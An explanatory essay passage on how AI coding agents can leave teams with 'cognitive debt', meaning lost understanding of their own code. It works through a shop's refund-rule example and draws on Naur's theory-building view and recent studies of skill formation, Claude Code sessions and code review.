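A better model also can't tell from the code alone what people intended. Suppose by next year four of the copies allow a refund until the parcel arrives, while the one in the accounts allows it only until the parcel leaves the warehouse. Somebody may have forgotten to update four copies after the policy changed, or an accountant may have asked for the exception. A model that merges the copies has to choose one rule for the whole shop. If nobody wrote down the reason, it should ask the manager, who may no longer remember.

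## What is lost when nobody understands the code

Suppose the shop's refund code is now one short function with clear names and good tests. One line makes an exception for the monthly accounts by stopping refunds once a parcel leaves the warehouse. The manager who may have asked for it has left the company, and nobody else knows whether the line is a mistake or something the tax adviser required. Static analysis finds nothing wrong with it, but nobody can safely change it or properly review a pull request that does.

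### Programs as theories

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur described this problem long before coding agents existed. Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of the program, which he called their theory of it. The code and its documentation come second. People who have the theory can do three things:

- explain which part of the real world each piece of the program deals with
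- justify why each piece is the way it is
- work out how a new demand fits into what is already there

Naur's main example concerns a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run. One group built it, and a second group that wanted to extend it received the full code, extensive documentation and personal advice. Even so, several of the second group's major proposals ignored features that the documentation discussed at length, and their patches would have ruined the design. The original group saw this instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers then took over the extended compiler without the original group's help. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

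Naur called a program dead once the team that holds its theory has broken up, even if the program still runs. He thought a new team could not rebuild the theory from documents alone, and advised new teams to throw the code away and start again.

His examples show that documents weren't enough for particular teams, but not that they can never be enough. To support that stronger claim, he argued that changing a program well means noticing how a new demand resembles something the program already does, and that nobody can write down rules for spotting such resemblances, any more than for recognising a face. Computers now recognise faces without anyone writing the rules, so this is no longer a good reason to think that only people can notice them. An agent may well notice that a new refund request resembles an old one, but it can't find out why the accounts are an exception if the only person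 who knew never wrote it down.

### Cognitive debt without code debt

In *cognitive debt*, Storey (2026), a software researcher at the University of Victoria, applied Naur's idea to software written with AI. She describes a student team that could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but when she questioned them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. The story illustrates the idea, but the code may have been messy too, so it isn't clear which problem stopped them.

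*Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) defines this debt as the gap between how much code exists and how much of it any person understands. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) instead compares what a team understands with what it needs to understand for its present or future work. If nobody at a shop has read the code that prints its address labels, that adds to the debt under Osmani's definition, but under the second it does so only if somebody will have to change or repair the code. The second definition is more useful, although teams often can't tell in advance which code they will need to understand.

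Either kind of debt can exist without the other. Suppose a programmer copies the refund rule into five places the night before a big sale. The copies are code debt, but because she remembers where they are and why she made them, she can still change the rule safely and answer a reviewer's questions. The tidy function with the unexplained exception has almost no code debt but leaves a serious gap in understanding.

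In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), Storey suggests that AI may reduce code debt while increasing cognitive debt. A team that leaves its clean-up to next year's model could end up in this position. She also distinguishes "intent debt", the lack of a written record of a system's goals and the reasons behind it. The shop has both cognitive and intent debt, because nobody remembers the reason for the exception and nobody recorded it.

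### What people learn when AI writes the code

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial for Anthropic with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library (ready-made code that other programs can use) for running several jobs at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks. Half of them had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and finding errors.

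According to Anthropic, the group with AI scored 50% on average and the group without it 67%. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors, which may be because the people without AI ran into more errors during the tasks, typically three instead of one, and had to fix them on their own.

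Scores varied a great deal with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
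| Relied on it to find and check errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or capable. The overall difference is better evidence because the researchers randomly chose who got the assistant. But the trial tested knowledge of a new library right after a short task. It didn't test whether people understood a program they were responsible for or could review one. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic calls them mostly junior, so the result may not be limited to beginners.

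Shen and Tamkin expected agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, but didn't test this. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing it in *(Im)Paired Programming*, where 54 computer science students built a variation of tic-tac-toe as a website. Some used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves.

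Students who used the agent built more accurate games in less time, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. All the students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it before did about as well as the others, or slightly better, but did worse when the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version. Their weaker understanding seemed to hold them back, although in a program this small, their better starting code made up for it.

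### Who decides what in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read each session and listed the meaningful decisions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to build it. Whether to write a refund rule once or in five places is usually a decision about how to build. If the person who ran the agent doesn't read the resulting code, there may be nobody who knows why it is structured the way it is.

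Claude also rated how much each person seemed to know about the task. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules a bookkeeping program had to enforce. A session was a "verified success" if the person appeared to get what they wanted and there was firm evidence, such as a passing test. Novices reached verified success in 15% of their sessions, and people with at least intermediate knowledge did so in 28–33%. Profession mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

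This supports the view that knowing the subject now matters more than being a trained programmer, but profession only roughly indicates coding skill. The expertise rating also partly reflects knowledge of the code. It depended in part on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make someone look like a novice.

The study also measures success only up to the end of the session, so it can't show whether people can maintain or oversee what they built. The cancel button with the guessed refund rule could count as a verified success, since its tests passed and the manager might have thanked the agent.

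### How lost understanding weakens oversight

**Shallower reviews** are the best-measured effect. In a LeadDev survey, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as human ones. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested people's ability to find faults rather than their confidence. Each of 35 participants wrote one short program by hand and another with a chat assistant. For a third task, they read only the description. The researchers then planted four faults in each of the participant's two programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task.

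| Code | Faults found | Average time | Marked lines that weren't faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

A colleague reviewing an agent's pull request is most like the people in the last row. Someone who ran the agent but never read the code it wrote is probably not much better off.

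The experiment may overstate the benefit of writing code by hand. Participants said they spotted 59% of the faults they found in their handwritten code because they remembered the original. Memory helps with faults that somebody adds later, but a programmer who made the mistake herself would remember the faulty line as correct. The AI also saved people about ten minutes of writing, and on tasks this small the loss of understanding added only 30 seconds of checking, though people missed more faults.

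When nobody understands the code, agents may ask **unanswerable questions**. This is an inference from SWE-Clar and HiL-Bench, where the simulated person had the answers, so the measured benefits depend on somebody knowing them. An agent may be right to ask whether the exception for the accounts is intentional, but whoever answers can only guess. No study seems to have counted how often this happens in real teams.

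That people make **vaguer requests** as they understand the code less is also an inference. *RealSWE* and AM-Bench measured the harm done by missing details, but neither tested whether people then leave out more of them. Anthropic's study can't settle this either, because Claude used the precision of people's instructions to judge their expertise. Among Balepur and colleagues' agent users, those who phrased requests in terms of the code understood it better than those who pasted in the task description (74% against 65%). However, only nine people phrased requests this way, and doing so may have taught them about the code.

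These effects could reinforce one another over months, as people who understand less approve more code they don't understand. The experiments lasted a few hours at most, so they can't show whether this happens.

### Libraries, compilers and explanations on demand

Programmers have always depended on code they don't read. Hardly anyone who uses a compiler knows how it works, and a typical program relies on many libraries written by strangers. Storey accepts this and says that a team needs enough shared understanding to make changes safely, not one person who understands everything. Tavantzis and colleagues likewise think AI has changed only the scale and speed at which people use code they don't understand.

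The comparison works well for some of what agents write. People can use a library without reading it because they know what it is supposed to do, many other users find its faults, and its maintainers can fix them. The shop could treat a function that converts centimetres to inches in much the same way, because its purpose is clear, a few tests cover it, and it would be easy to rewrite.

The refund code is different. Only this shop uses it, so no one else will report its faults, and there is no outside maintainer to ask. Its rules also change whenever the shop's policy does. Nor is an agent simply a compiler for English. A compiler follows published rules, while in AM-Bench, agents given the same ambiguous goal often succeeded on one attempt and failed on the next. (An abandoned library can leave a team in the same trouble as the refund code, which is one reason careful teams check who maintains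 a library before using it.)

Another reply is that nobody needs to remember how the code works if an agent can explain it on request. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, passes on a suggestion that the model write each plan twice, once in technical detail for itself and once as a readable essay for the person. The evidence on explanations is mixed. In Shen and Tamkin's study, participants who asked for explanations did well on the quiz. But in Balepur and colleagues' study, the six people who asked the agent to explain the code had the lowest average comprehension of any group, at 64%, though they may have asked because they were already confused.

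An agent can usually explain what code does by reading it, but the code may not show why it was written that way. If someone asked about the exception for the accounts, an agent could give a plausible explanation involving tax, and nobody at the shop could tell whether it was true. Storey warns that generated explanations can make a team appear to understand its code when it doesn't.

Some teams also leave repairs to the agent. A developer quoted in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) says that when people can't understand the code behind a bug, he has an AI fix it and then runs the existing tests. This can keep software running for a long time, but it also preserves any wrong behavior that the tests require.

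Some commenters told Storey that good specifications, reviews and documentation already prevent this loss. In *cognitive debt revisited*, Storey (2026) agrees in principle but says AI makes it easier for a program to change faster than people's understanding of it. She has suggested that at least one person should fully understand each AI-written change before release, which would be very hard at companies where agents write most of the code.

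A team could instead apply her rule to code that implements its own policies, and rely on tests for code that works like a library. It could also require a written reason for every exception. Writing a reason such as "The tax adviser wants sent parcels left out of this month's refunds" takes less than a minute while somebody still knows it.
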